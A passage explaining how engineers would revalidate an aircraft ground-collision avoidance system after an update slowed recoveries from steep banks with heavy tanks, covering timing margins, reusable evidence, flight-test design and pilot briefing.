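To be safe after the update, the system would need to begin some recoveries 1.8 seconds before the last possible moment, which pilots would find too early. If it kept to 1.5 seconds, the aircraft could hit the ground when all the errors were at their worst. In a dive like that of the F-22 saved in 2021 (42 degrees nose-down at about 800 miles per hour), the aircraft would descend roughly 470 feet in an extra 0.6 seconds. Engineers therefore have to correct the predicted recovery and then fly the aircraft to check that the remaining error is 0.6 seconds.

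Much of the earlier evidence still applies. The terrain map and sensors haven't changed, and neither has the 1.5-second limit, which describes pilots' tolerance. If engineers confirm that the update changed nothing else, recoveries without heavy tanks still count, as do recoveries from dives in which the wings were already level. Recoveries from a steep bank with heavy tanks no longer count, including any that saved a life.

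For the new flights, the team can add 5,000 feet to the terrain map so that the system avoids imaginary ground well above the real ground. If the roll times in 16 recoveries from the same bank and speed have a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, the team will know the average to within about 0.05 seconds. But the safety margin depends on the slowest recoveries, so the team also has to test different speeds, bank angles and fuel loads.

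The squadron should learn about the slower roll before it flies with the update. Pilots could watch recordings of the new recoveries, and a few could fly them at the raised height and say whether the system took over too early. Until the tests are finished, crews should treat the system as unproven in steep banks with heavy tanks, and the squadron could restrict low flying in that configuration.

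The team could keep so much evidence only because it could trace the update's effects. If a neural network had controlled the recovery, retraining it to handle heavy tanks might also have changed its behaviour without tanks. The team would then have needed to repeat recoveries in both configurations, including the wings-level dives that had never caused trouble.
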